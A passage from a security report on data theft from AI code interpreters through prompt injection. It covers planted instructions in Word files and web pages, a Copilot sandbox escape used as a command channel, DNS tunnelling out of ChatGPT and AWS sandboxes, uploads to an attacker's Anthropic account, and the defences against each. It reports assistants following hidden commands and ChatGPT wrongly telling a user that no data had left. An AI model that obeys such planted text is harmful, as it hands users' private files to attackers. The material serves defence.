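Blocking pictures from unapproved sites works only if attackers can't collect data through the approved ones. Willison describes two lists of approved sites that failed to prevent this. Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data there. The list for the email assistant Superhuman included a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent in a picture request.

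The check must also happen before the answer reaches the browser. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports an attack that could take emails and login codes from Microsoft 365 Copilot after one click on a link. Copilot's filter turned its output into plain text only once the answer was complete. According to SoylentNews, the browser loaded a picture in the answer while Copilot was still writing, and the request went through Microsoft's search engine Bing, which was on the approved list. Microsoft patched the flaw in June 2026.

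### Willison's three conditions

According to Willison, an assistant is open to this kind of theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Piltch's experiment shows why removing any one of the three conditions stops the attack. Without uploaded files, there would have been nothing to collect. If ChatGPT had opened only pages from trusted authors, it would never have read the instructions on his page. And if it couldn't have opened a web address it had built itself, or leaked the data in some other way, the encoded password would have stayed in the chat, where only its owner could see it. Blocking every way to send data out works even if the model follows all of the attacker's instructions.

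Hosted interpreters exist to work on users' data, so providers can rarely remove their access to it. Keeping out untrusted content is also difficult. When researchers showed that a customer's support request could make the programming assistant Cursor leak an access token, Cursor's developers recommended connecting it only to trusted content. Willison points out that attackers have too many ways to plant text for this to be reliable. He finds that the route for sending data out is generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove.

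But a way out can be hard to recognize. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an assistant that carries out office tasks, could email its user without asking for approval. The emails could contain images hosted elsewhere, so data leaked when the user opened the email. Sandboxes have also leaked data through DNS lookups and, in Claude's case, through the approved address of Anthropic's file service. An attacker who only wants to do damage, as with Park's link-replacing program, doesn't need to get data out.

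### A document that opened a channel into Copilot

Lahav's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Rubrik Zero Labs published in August 2026, began with an ordinary-looking Word document that contained hidden instructions. When a user uploaded it and asked Copilot to fill in some details, Copilot ran code that escaped the sandbox to the host and contacted the attacker from there.

Lahav first thought this would give him only the documents that passed through the sandbox during that session. He then realized that an attacker could also use the connection to send text into the sandbox and have it arrive in the chat as a program's output. The hidden instructions told Copilot to treat this output as a request and return the result over the same connection. The attacker could read each result before choosing the next request.

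Copilot answered with the victim's access, so the channel reached far more data than the sandbox held. It stayed open until the attacker stopped or the conversation reached its maximum number of turns. Rubrik Zero Labs calls this "remote prompt execution". The victim saw only a harmless reply about the document, according to Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, which covers Lahav's November 2026 briefing in Tokyo.

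The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes a close forerunner of the attack, called Reprompt. One click on a link made the consumer version of Copilot fetch a series of instructions from an attacker's server. Copilot's safeguard against leaks applied only to the first request, so the attacker told Copilot to do everything twice. Reprompt used the internet access Microsoft had given Copilot, whereas Lahav had to break out of the sandbox to create a connection.

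At the Tokyo briefing, Lahav said the sandbox had exposed more to attack than it needed to. A provider can make an escape less useful to an attacker by restricting the host's connections to the few services it needs. It can also block the model's access to email and other files while the model is acting on a program's output, so text from the sandbox can't trigger new searches of the user's data.

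Microsoft fixed the flaws before Lahav published them. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 9 June, rates the escape as critical and says nobody is known to have exploited it. Copilot's customers didn't have to do anything, but companies that run their own containers on Microsoft's Kubernetes service have to update their machines because those machines contained the same vulnerable program.

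The repair closed this escape but left Copilot vulnerable to other planted instructions. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes another ongoing channel, through a malicious "Skill", an add-on that gives the assistant instructions for a task. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email, none of which required the victim to click anything.

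### How much training, filters and approval help

The largest set of measured success rates comes from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some methods worked in about half of the 41 scenarios and against several model families.

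These rates are only a rough guide to a hosted interpreter. The scenarios included deleted data and unwanted payments as well as theft. Newer versions of the models have also come out since, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026.

A low rate per attempt still gives a persistent attacker a good chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

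1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634, or about 63%.

| Success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 139 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 69 |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | 99.99% | 8 |

Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who repeats the same text against the same model will probably do worse than the table suggests, because the model tends to respond the same way each time. Someone who learns from each failure can do much better, which is why Willison says that in security "99% is a failing grade". Ye and colleagues cite earlier research in which human attackers routinely reached a 100% success rate against models with nearly perfect scores on safety tests.

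Training has made models better at resisting familiar attacks. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary command on a web page, most of the models they tested sent the file away in 0 to 2% of attempts, though one did so in 26%. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to 56–70%. In a related test with harmful chat requests, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10% when they changed the imitation's style but not its argument. They conclude that the models have memorized known attacks but still don't identify where a text comes from. Training a model to treat every upload as a possible attack would make it refuse some uploads that its user wants.

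Input filters have a similar weakness, and David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Checks on generated code are no more reliable. Copilot refused to list the sandbox's processes when Lahav asked directly, but usually ran the same code when he disguised it as part of a harmless test. Claude also began to refuse Rehberger's attack through Anthropic's file service, but SecurityWeek reports that the attack worked again after he changed it.

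User approval can stop an attack that has already deceived the model if users understand what they are approving. They can learn very little from a long encoded address, so the request should name the destination and the files whose contents would leave. Requests should also be rare, because people who see one every few minutes soon stop reading them. If the model lets through 1% of attacks and the user wrongly approves one in ten of those, 0.1% of attacks succeed, and the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 9.5%. Approval can't stop a leak through an image that loads automatically, because the user never sees a request.

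David C also recommends logging what the model reads and writes and which tools it calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. An attack that works 1% of the time fails an average of 99 times before it first succeeds. An attacker who spreads these attempts over many companies may go unnoticed by each of them, so the provider is in the best position to see the pattern.

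## Blocking the network, including name lookups

An attacker who controls the model's code still has to get the data out of the sandbox. Most providers block direct internet connections, but the code may still be able to look up domain names, and a lookup can carry data to the attacker's server. This method, called DNS tunnelling, worked against ChatGPT until February 2026 and against AWS's hosted interpreter until April 2026.

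### How a lookup carries data out

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses computers use to contact each other. A program sends the name to a resolver, a server that finds the matching address. The resolver usually belongs to the provider or its cloud company. It runs outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet.

Suppose hostile code has read a patient's file, and the attacker owns the domain attacker.example. The data can then leave in four steps:

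1. The code puts the data in front of the attacker's domain, which gives smith-diabetes.attacker.example.
2. The code asks the resolver for the address of this name.
3. The resolver has no record of the name, so it finds out which server answers for attacker.example. The owner of a domain chooses that server, so here it is the attacker's.
4. The resolver sends the full name to the attacker's server, which writes "smith-diabetes" in its log.

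A firewall that blocks connections to the internet doesn't stop code from sending data out in the names it looks up, because the sandbox contacts only the resolver. The name doesn't have to exist, and the code never has to connect to the address it asked for. Caching recent answers doesn't prevent this, because new data makes a new name that the resolver must pass on.

An attacker can use name lookups to send commands into the sandbox as well as to take results out. The attacker controls the server that answers the lookups, and its answers return to the code in the sandbox.

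Providers that leave the resolver in place usually have a practical reason. Programs find package repositories and cloud storage by name, so a sandbox that uses any outside service normally needs some way to turn names into addresses.

### How much data fits into lookups

The part of a name between two dots can have at most 63 characters. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), a security company's report on an attack against AWS's interpreter, describes a demonstration that used up to 60 of them. The demonstration wrote its data in base64, a common notation that uses 64 different characters. Each character then represents 6 bits, so one lookup carries

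60 × 6 / 8 = 45 bytes.

At 45 bytes per lookup, stealing one megabyte takes about 22,000 lookups. The table shows how long different thefts would take at one lookup per second.

| Data | Size | Lookups | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An access key | 40 bytes | 1 | 1 second |
| A patient's name and diagnosis | 200 bytes | 5 | 5 seconds |
| About two pages of text | 4,500 bytes | 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
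| A spreadsheet | 1 MB | 22,223 | 6 hours 10 minutes |

An attacker can do somewhat better, because a whole name may have up to 253 characters. Three long parts in one name would carry 135 bytes, so a megabyte would take about 7,400 lookups, which still makes DNS a poor way to steal large files.

Name lookups can carry enough data to steal the most valuable small files. BeyondTrust's demonstration copied three made-up files containing customer records, access keys and quarterly revenue. Together they came to 601 bytes, which fits into 15 lookups.

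Name lookups can carry only a little data at a time, but a language model makes them more useful to an attacker. Ordinary malware would have to send a whole spreadsheet or search it for patterns such as card numbers. A model can identify the important information in the spreadsheet and send only that.

### The leak in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's container blocked ordinary outbound requests, as Willison also found, but the security company Check Point discovered that it could still look up domain names. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) explains how an attacker could have used these lookups to follow a conversation.

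The attack needed a single prompt, which the victim pasted into the chat. People often copy prompts from websites that promise better results, and an attacker could advertise one as a trick for unlocking paid features. A victim who expects a trick is less likely to worry about a long or unreadable passage. Once the victim pasted the prompt, every new message in the conversation could leak. The prompt determined whether the attacker received the user's own words, text from uploaded files or the model's conclusions.

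An attacker could put the same instructions into a custom GPT, so nobody had to paste in the prompt. OpenAI doesn't let builders read other people's conversations with their GPTs, but the flaw gave them a way to do it.

Check Point Research demonstrated this with a GPT that played a personal doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, and described some symptoms. The GPT gave a medical assessment, as the user expected, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the assessment.

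The user then asked whether the data had gone anywhere. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't, and that the file was only in a secure internal location. According to Check Point Research, the model assumed the sandbox couldn't send data out, so it didn't recognize the lookups as a transfer. The demonstration doesn't prove this explanation. Whatever its cause, the denial isn't evidence that the data stayed in the container, because a model has access only to the text in its context, not to the container's outgoing traffic.

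OpenAI's approval step didn't help either. When a GPT sends data to an outside service through an "Action", an official connection to that service, ChatGPT shows the user the destination and the data and asks for permission. The name lookups didn't go through an Action, so the user saw no permission request.

The researchers also ran commands in the container from outside, using the lookups to carry data in both directions. These commands bypassed the model, so it could not refuse them, and their results never appeared in the chat. This gave the researchers control of the sandbox but not of the host.

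OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it completed the fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the flaw maliciously, but victims would have noticed nothing, and only a search of old lookup records could reveal a theft. Check Point Research doesn't describe how OpenAI closed the path, so outsiders can't tell whether the container now has no resolver or a restricted one.

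In a companion post, Check Point argues that companies need a separate layer of security on top of the AI provider's own, and recommends its own products. Such a layer might catch a hostile prompt before an employee submits it. But these lookups started in OpenAI's data centre and never crossed the customer's network, so the extra layer couldn't have detected them and only OpenAI could block them.

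### An earlier report about ChatGPT

Kai Aizen, an independent security researcher, says he reported a DNS leak in ChatGPT in January 2025 and OpenAI dismissed it. According to *Dual Critical Failures* (Aizen, 2025), code in the sandbox printed text that looked like domain names, ChatGPT's canvas (a side panel for documents and code) displayed it, and the user's browser, not the sandbox, looked up the names.

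His evidence for this is thin, because the log he prints comes from a test resolver on his own computer and doesn't show that data from ChatGPT reached a server on the internet. The other half of his report is about running code inside the sandbox with a malicious file, which is an intended feature under OpenAI's bounty terms. That may explain the dismissal, although Aizen also claims a "silent patch" in his timeline.

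The route is plausible, though, because browsers sometimes look up the names in links before anyone clicks. No sandbox setting could prevent such a leak, so the provider would have to stop the chat page from turning a program's output into links, much as it has to control which images the page loads.

### The "Sandbox" mode of AWS AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of AWS services for building AI agents, includes a hosted interpreter that runs in Firecracker microVMs. Customers choose between three network modes. Public mode allows full internet access. VPC mode connects the interpreter to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer sets up within AWS. AWS advertised the third, Sandbox mode, as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

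Kinnaird McQuade of BeyondTrust tested Sandbox mode's promised network block by having code inside it contact a server he was watching. The command failed with an error, as it should have, but the server still received the name lookup. A provider that checks only for the error would wrongly conclude that its network block works.

McQuade reported the problem on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later. AWS's security team asked for a fuller demonstration, and on 20 October he submitted one in which a spreadsheet with planted instructions led the model to write code that opened a two-way channel. The channel let him run commands and read any cloud storage the interpreter had permission to open.

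AWS deployed a fix on 1 November. On 17 November it told McQuade that the fix "was rolled back due to other factors" and that a more robust one was on the way. On 23 December it told him that it would not fix the problem and would change the documentation instead. AWS rated the problem's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and sent McQuade a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same leak independently and reported it on the day AWS told McQuade about the rollback. The researchers noticed that the microVM held an address for uploading logs to S3, AWS's storage service. Uploading to that address would require a name lookup, so they tried looking up other names. Google's domain name also resolved, although the sandbox blocked direct traffic to Google. They then looked up a name under their own domain, and the lookup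 reached their server immediately.

In a public statement that BeyondTrust reprints, AWS said its services were "operating as expected". It said it had enabled DNS in Sandbox mode so that code could access S3, and it advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode. AWS thanked McQuade for prompting it to clarify the documentation, which now included the phrase "limited external network access".

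This defence explains why Sandbox mode needed a resolver, but not why the resolver had to resolve every name on the internet, since access to S3 requires only AWS's own names. The original wording also matters because customers relied on it when they chose the mode. Unit 42 points out that people who trust a sandbox give the code inside it permissions they would never give to code with open internet access.

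BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. AWS closed the leak on 15 April, more than seven months after the first report.

Many accounts were written during those four weeks and still describe the leak as open. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that AWS changed its documentation instead of issuing a patch. OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, also refers to AWS's decision not to patch. Even BeyondTrust's updated article, which has a correction at the top, still contains the old advice further down.

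Two later tests confirm the remedy. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026) reports that on 26 April, code in Sandbox mode could no longer look up Google or GitHub, while the four AWS names tested still resolved. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* also found that Google's name no longer resolved, but warns that code can still send data out through S3. AWS's guide, *Resource management*, now mentions S3 access and no longer mentions DNS.

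Gebala believes AWS had tightened Sandbox mode before Unit 42 published on 7 April, and suggests that Unit 42 may have tested what AWS now calls Public mode. That is unlikely, because Unit 42 found direct connections blocked and Public mode permits them. BeyondTrust had also observed the same results as Unit 42. Gebala's own test came too late to show when AWS made the change, so BeyondTrust's date, which comes from its correspondence with AWS, is more reliable.

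### Why a private network can still leak

Gebala also tested the mode that AWS recommends for complete isolation. He put an interpreter in a private network with no route to the internet. Every connection to an outside address failed, but Google's domain name still resolved.

The cause is the resolver that AWS supplies to every private network by default. It looks up any public name by sending its own queries to the internet, so it still works when the customer's network has no internet route.

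Gebala then turned on AWS's DNS Firewall, which filters lookups before they leave the network. He allowed names ending in amazonaws.com and blocked all others. The same code in the same network could still look up AWS's services but could no longer look up Google. He didn't test a complete data theft before or after the change. But since tunnelling depends on the resolver forwarding lookups for a domain the attacker controls, his result is good evidence that the filter blocks it.

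Unit 42 reports that AWS recommends using this filter together with VPC mode. A customer who switches to VPC mode without adding the filter may be less protected against DNS tunnelling than one who stays with today's Sandbox mode. Customers could also misread AWS's automatic compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which flags interpreters in Public or Sandbox mode because it requires a private network. Passing it doesn't show that anyone has restricted DNS lookups.

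### Controls that stop the leak and controls that slow it

The controls differ in what happens to a lookup of a name the provider has never approved.

| Control | What happens to the lookup | Does it stop the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking direct connections only | The resolver passes it on | No |
| No resolver within reach | It can't leave the sandbox | Yes |
| A resolver that answers only fixed names | The resolver refuses it | Yes |
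| A blocklist of known hostile domains | The resolver passes it on unless the domain is listed | No, because attackers can register new domains |
| A limit or alarm on the number of lookups | The resolver passes it on until the count is too high | No, it only slows the leak |
| Query logging | The resolver passes it on and records it | No, but it helps an investigation |

An interpreter that only analyzes uploaded files doesn't need to look up domain names. The provider can give a container an empty network namespace, or create a microVM without a network card, and pass code and results through a direct channel to the host. The host has to block the sandbox's network traffic, because even if the provider deletes the resolver's address from the sandbox's settings, hostile code can contain the address of another resolver.

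If the sandbox needs a few outside services, the provider can run a resolver that holds a short list of complete names with their addresses and refuses all other lookups. The resolver must never forward a lookup from the sandbox. It can refresh its addresses on its own schedule, because large services often change theirs.

Filters that permit a pattern, such as every name ending in amazonaws.com, are easier to maintain. But they forward lookups for any name that fits the pattern, including made-up ones. Gebala's rule is reasonable because AWS runs the servers that receive those lookups. A pattern for a hosting company's domain would be dangerous if the company let customers run name servers under it.

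A sandbox may also reach the network through a proxy, a server that makes requests on its behalf, as ChatGPT's sandbox does to get software packages. The proxy has to check that a requested name is permitted before looking it up. Otherwise, any data encoded in the name has already left by the time the proxy refuses the request.

Logs of name lookups can show what an attacker stole, because the names contain the stolen data. The logs therefore need the same protection as users' files. Logging can't prevent a theft, but without it, a provider that discovers an open resolver can't tell its customers whether anyone used it.

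Limiting the number of lookups works well against the theft of large files but does little to protect short secrets. Suppose the provider ends any session that makes 200 lookups in an hour. At 45 bytes per lookup, code that stops at 199 can still send out 8,955 bytes every hour, about four pages of text. If the provider lowers the limit to 20, the code can still send 855 bytes an hour, more than the three files in BeyondTrust's demonstration. The lower limit may also end the sessions of ordinary programs that contact many services.

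Counting the different names looked up under each domain is a better test for tunneling than counting all lookups. A tunnel needs a new name for every piece of data, while ordinary programs repeatedly look up the same few names. An attacker can respond by spreading the names over several domains or waiting longer between lookups.

According to Gebala, AWS's basic filter costs $0.60 per million lookups. The advanced rules, which try to recognize tunnelling, cost $0.16 an hour for each private network, or about $117 a month. For a sandbox with a short list of permitted names, the basic filter is both cheaper and more secure.

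An alarm on name lookups is much more useful once the provider has blocked unknown names, because the provider can check every refused lookup instead of guessing how many lookups are too many. Often the model has only tried to install a package or open a web page that isn't available. But if the refused names are long, apparently random and all under one unfamiliar domain, the provider should end the session and find out which document or prompt triggered the lookups.

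## Allowing only approved destinations

A sandbox without a network connection can't install a missing package or download current exchange rates. Many providers therefore let the code contact a short list of approved destinations. But an approved destination may allow uses the provider didn't intend. Researchers made Claude's code send a user's files to another person's account through Anthropic's own address, which was on the list.

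### What interpreters need from the network

Installing packages is the most common reason for opening the network. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, says that Python's package installer, pip, needs access to two hosts: pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org. An entry for an exact name doesn't cover its subdomains, so lists tend to grow as programs fail to reach hosts that aren't listed. The "Balanced" setting of Docker's sandboxes permits AI providers, package managers, operating system packages, code hosts, container registries, cloud services and certificate validation.

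Providers can limit how long a destination is open. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), a post for the hosting company Vercel, recommends installing packages during a trusted setup phase and removing access before generated code runs. Providers should load the user's files only after removing access, because a malicious package could otherwise send them out of the sandbox.

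This works if the provider knows in advance which packages a task needs. A model often needs another one partway through a session, when the user's spreadsheet is already in the sandbox. The provider can fetch the package itself and copy it in. If it leaves the route open, the filter has to withstand attacks from hostile code for the whole session.

### How a filter handles one connection

Suppose pip is downloading a package while a second script, written on the instructions of a malicious document, tries to reach attacker.example. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, beyond the script's reach. Linux on the host redirects outgoing connections and name lookups to the firewall, which handles them in these steps:

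1. A program looks up a name. The firewall applies the allowlist here too, so it refuses the lookup of attacker.example before the name can carry any data out.
2. The program opens a connection protected by TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. At the start of the connection, the program states the name of the site it wants, normally without encryption.
3. The firewall compares this name with the allowlist and the numeric address with any permitted or blocked ranges.
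4. If the destination passes, the firewall connects to it and forwards the encrypted traffic without reading it. Otherwise the connection fails.

The provider can save failed attempts by telling the model which destinations are open.

Anthropic uses a different arrangement in Managed Agents, its service for running agents. Pluto Security found the address of a proxy in ten environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. The address included a token, valid for four hours, that listed the permitted hosts. Hostile code can ignore these variables and try to connect directly, so such a proxy restricts it only if the network blocks every other route.

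Other rules can undo an allowlist. Vercel's developer guide, *Sandbox firewall*, warns that code can reach any machine in a permitted address range, regardless of the domain rules. If a policy permits address ranges but no domains, the sandbox can look up every name on the internet, which makes DNS tunnelling possible again.

Even a simple destination filter can stop an attack that the model doesn't recognize. Anthropic's engineering post of 25 May 2026, *How we contain Claude across products*, describes an internal exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with a request to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect, but a filter would have blocked the unknown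 address.

### Names, certificates and contents

Code can sometimes get past a check on the requested name through a technique called domain fronting. Large hosting companies serve many customers' sites from the same machines, and a web request includes the site's name a second time, in a "Host" header inside the encrypted connection. Code can give an approved name at the start and a different one in the header. If the server accepts the mismatch, the request reaches a site that isn't on the list. Vercel says that many hosting companies reject such requests, but that its own firewall doesn't by default.

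Hostile code can also write "github.com" as the name at the start of the connection while connecting to the attacker's machine. A filter can prevent this by choosing the address itself or by checking the server's certificate, a digital document that ties a domain name to a server's encryption key. An attacker can't normally get a valid certificate for github.com. The current version of TLS encrypts the certificate, so a filter that only watches the connection can't read it. Checking the certificate also doesn't reveal what the program is sending or whose account will receive it.

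A proxy has to decrypt a request to see its contents. The program's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. Programs in the sandbox accept this only if they trust the certificates that the proxy presents, so the provider sets up the sandbox to trust its own certificate authority, which issues those certificates. Cloudflare (2026) creates a separate authority for every sandbox and keeps its private key outside the sandbox, so code in one sandbox can't use the key to impersonate websites in another.

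The three checks would see different parts of an upload to api.anthropic.com:

| Check | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requested name | The program asked for api.anthropic.com | The site named inside the request, the account and the file |
| Certificate | The server really belongs to that domain | The account and the file |
| Decrypted request | The function used, the account's key and the file | What the service does with the file afterwards |

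A proxy that can read requests can apply much narrower rules. NVIDIA's default policy for one coding agent lists the programs that may contact the language model and the kinds of request they may send. The proxy can also add credentials to a request, which keeps them out of the sandbox.

Such rules are easy to get wrong. On Vercel, a rule for requests to one path doesn't block requests to other paths on the same domain. Requests to those other paths go straight to the destination unless the developer adds a final rule that rejects everything else.

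Decrypting traffic also causes problems. Programs that keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities fail until someone adds the proxy's authority, and the proxy needs strong protection because it can read private data. The proxy is also better at recognizing permitted requests than stolen data. For example, a rule that searches uploads for customers' names will find nothing if the code encrypts the file first.

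### Uploads from Claude to a stranger's account

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude's interpreter network access. The default setting, "Package managers only", allowed connections only to a short list of domains. Johann Rehberger, who had earlier reported the shared containers in ChatGPT, noticed that the first entry was api.anthropic.com, the address developers use to access Anthropic's models.

Developers can also store files there. Each request includes an API key, a secret that identifies an account, and uploaded files go to that account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Rehberger exploited this. He hid instructions in a document and supplied a key to his own account. When the victim asked Claude to analyze the document, Claude retrieved the victim's last conversation, saved it as a file in the sandbox and ran a few lines of Python that used Rehberger's key to upload the file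 to his account.

Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, and the code could upload several files. At 45 bytes per lookup, DNS tunnelling would need about 667,000 lookups to move 30 MB, or nearly eight days at one per second. An attacker could therefore move data much faster through the approved address than through the DNS resolvers that OpenAI and AWS had overlooked.

Rehberger reported the attack on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope and classed it as a model safety issue. He disagreed, because the default network settings had made the theft possible regardless of the model's weaknesses. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such attacks are in scope and that it shouldn't have closed the report.

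Anthropic's documentation had already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to third parties, and it advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Watching Claude is weak protection against an upload that may finish in seconds, and users who had chosen the "Package managers only" setting had little reason to expect one.

The route was still open in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work on the user's computer. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same theft two days after the release. The victim gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a Word file presented as instructions for analyzing them. The file also contained a command hidden in white, one-point type.

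The command was for Claude to use the attacker's key to upload the largest file it could find. Claude sent a loan estimate that contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers, and Cowork never asked for approval. This test used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists planted instructions better, sent customer records to the attacker in the same way.

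Anthropic's engineers explain in their post that Cowork's proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list. They had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but they now regard each entry as a "capability grant", since allowing api.anthropic.com had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

The fix was a second proxy, which decrypts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the session's own token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. Rehberger had recommended much the same restriction in October, saying that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

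The new proxy runs inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Code that became root in the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy. The provider of a hosted interpreter can avoid this risk by running the check on the host, where it can also see which sandbox sent each request. Anthropic describes the fix only for Cowork and doesn't say whether it added the same check to the claude.ai interpreter, where Rehberger found the flaw.

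### Approving a function instead of a domain

Allowing a domain lets code use any feature of the service there, on anyone's behalf. Rehberger suspected that other domains on Claude's list would permit similar thefts. GitHub, where programmers publish and share code, is a plausible candidate because anyone can open an account there. Code with an attacker's access token could upload a spreadsheet to the attacker's private project, and a filter that checks only the domain couldn't distinguish this from ordinary use.

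Before approving a service, a provider should find out whether strangers can open accounts there and receive uploads. If they can, the proxy should accept only the session's own credentials or block uploads. Blocking uploads works for an interpreter that only installs packages, because that requires only downloads.

A service that fetches other web addresses on request needs particular care, because it can pass data to destinations that aren't on the list. A provider can keep sandboxes from contacting public package sites by running its own package server, which downloads approved packages and supplies them to the sandboxes. But the package server becomes a target. GitLab (2026) describes how agents under test reached the internet through an approved package service in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. A package server therefore needs prompt security updates and its own restrictions on what it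 may contact.

### The certificate flaw in Vercel Sandbox

An approved server can forward data even if nobody designed it to fetch addresses for its users. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw of this kind that the security startup AIR found in Vercel Sandbox and published on 12 October 2026.

AIR's researchers had code in the sandbox send a specially made certificate to an approved server. When the server processed the certificate, it sent a request carrying the data to a machine the researchers controlled. Certificates can contain web addresses where a server can look up more information about the issuer, which probably made this possible. The sandbox contacted only the approved server, so the firewall had no forbidden connection to block.

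The flaw lets data out of the microVM while the code stays inside, although AIR presents it as a way for agents to escape the sandbox. The attack works only if an approved server reacts to the certificate in the right way, so the risk depends on which destinations the developer has permitted. A sandbox with no network access cannot reach such a server.

Vercel told AIR that it needed time to find a fix. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, said Vercel didn't yet know how to repair the flaw. Vercel didn't immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack but couldn't rule it out.

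Hoffman calls the leak very hard to patch. In principle, if the code sends the certificate while setting up the connection, a proxy that decrypts connections could keep it from reaching the server. Vercel's firewall decrypts traffic only for domains where the developer has added rules about the requests themselves. Decrypting all traffic would break some programs and expose more private data to the proxy.

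The flaw appears to be old. If so, it already existed in August, when Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million in total for escapes from its sandbox. That challenge focused on isolation and paid the most for access to another customer's data.

### Network defaults compared

Many developers never change the default network settings, which differ even between products from the same company. OpenAI's hosted shell containers, in which a model runs commands for a developer's application, have no outbound network access by default. To enable it, an administrator has to set an allowlist for the organization, and the developer has to request network access when creating the container. The sandboxes for OpenAI's Agents API can contact the whole internet unless the developer restricts them or inherits a stricter template.

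| Service | Default | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted shell | No outbound access | An allowlist |
| OpenAI, Agents API | Full outbound access | No access, or 1 to 100 exact host names |
| Anthropic, Claude for teams and companies | Package managers only | No access, package managers plus chosen domains, or all domains |
| AWS AgentCore | The customer chooses a mode | Sandbox mode with access to S3, a private network, or full access |
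| Vercel Sandbox | Full outbound access | No access, or chosen domains and address ranges |

Microsoft says the same kind of shell container has no outbound access on Azure. The Gemini sandbox that Carta and Gardner searched in 2024 had none either. A private network on AWS still needs a DNS filter to stop name lookups.

For an interpreter that only analyzes uploaded files, no network access is the best default. "Package managers only" is a reasonable compromise if the proxy also restricts what code can do at each address. Full access makes sense for code that handles no private data, but it still lets hostile code attack other machines on the internet.

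Customers can't judge these settings by their names alone, as the first entry on Claude's list showed. Willison complains that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, but he praises Anthropic's post as an exception. A provider should publish the full list of permitted domains and state whether its proxy checks accounts and requests or only domain names.

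Some products let the user extend the list during a task. Claude Code's proxy permits only approved domains and normally asks the user about each new one, according to Anthropic. But Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of all permission requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them.

Companies that use several assistants also have to set the rules more than once. PromptArmor lists separate network settings for Claude's chat, for Claude Code on a developer's computer and for Claude Code in the cloud. An administrator who blocks a domain in the chat settings may therefore leave it open to the same employees in Claude Code.

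## Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Even a perfectly isolated program can do harm outside its sandbox if it holds a password, API key, access token or other credential for an outside system. A database that receives a valid password carries out the request, whether an employee or a hostile script sent it. A stronger sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the code doesn't have to break out.

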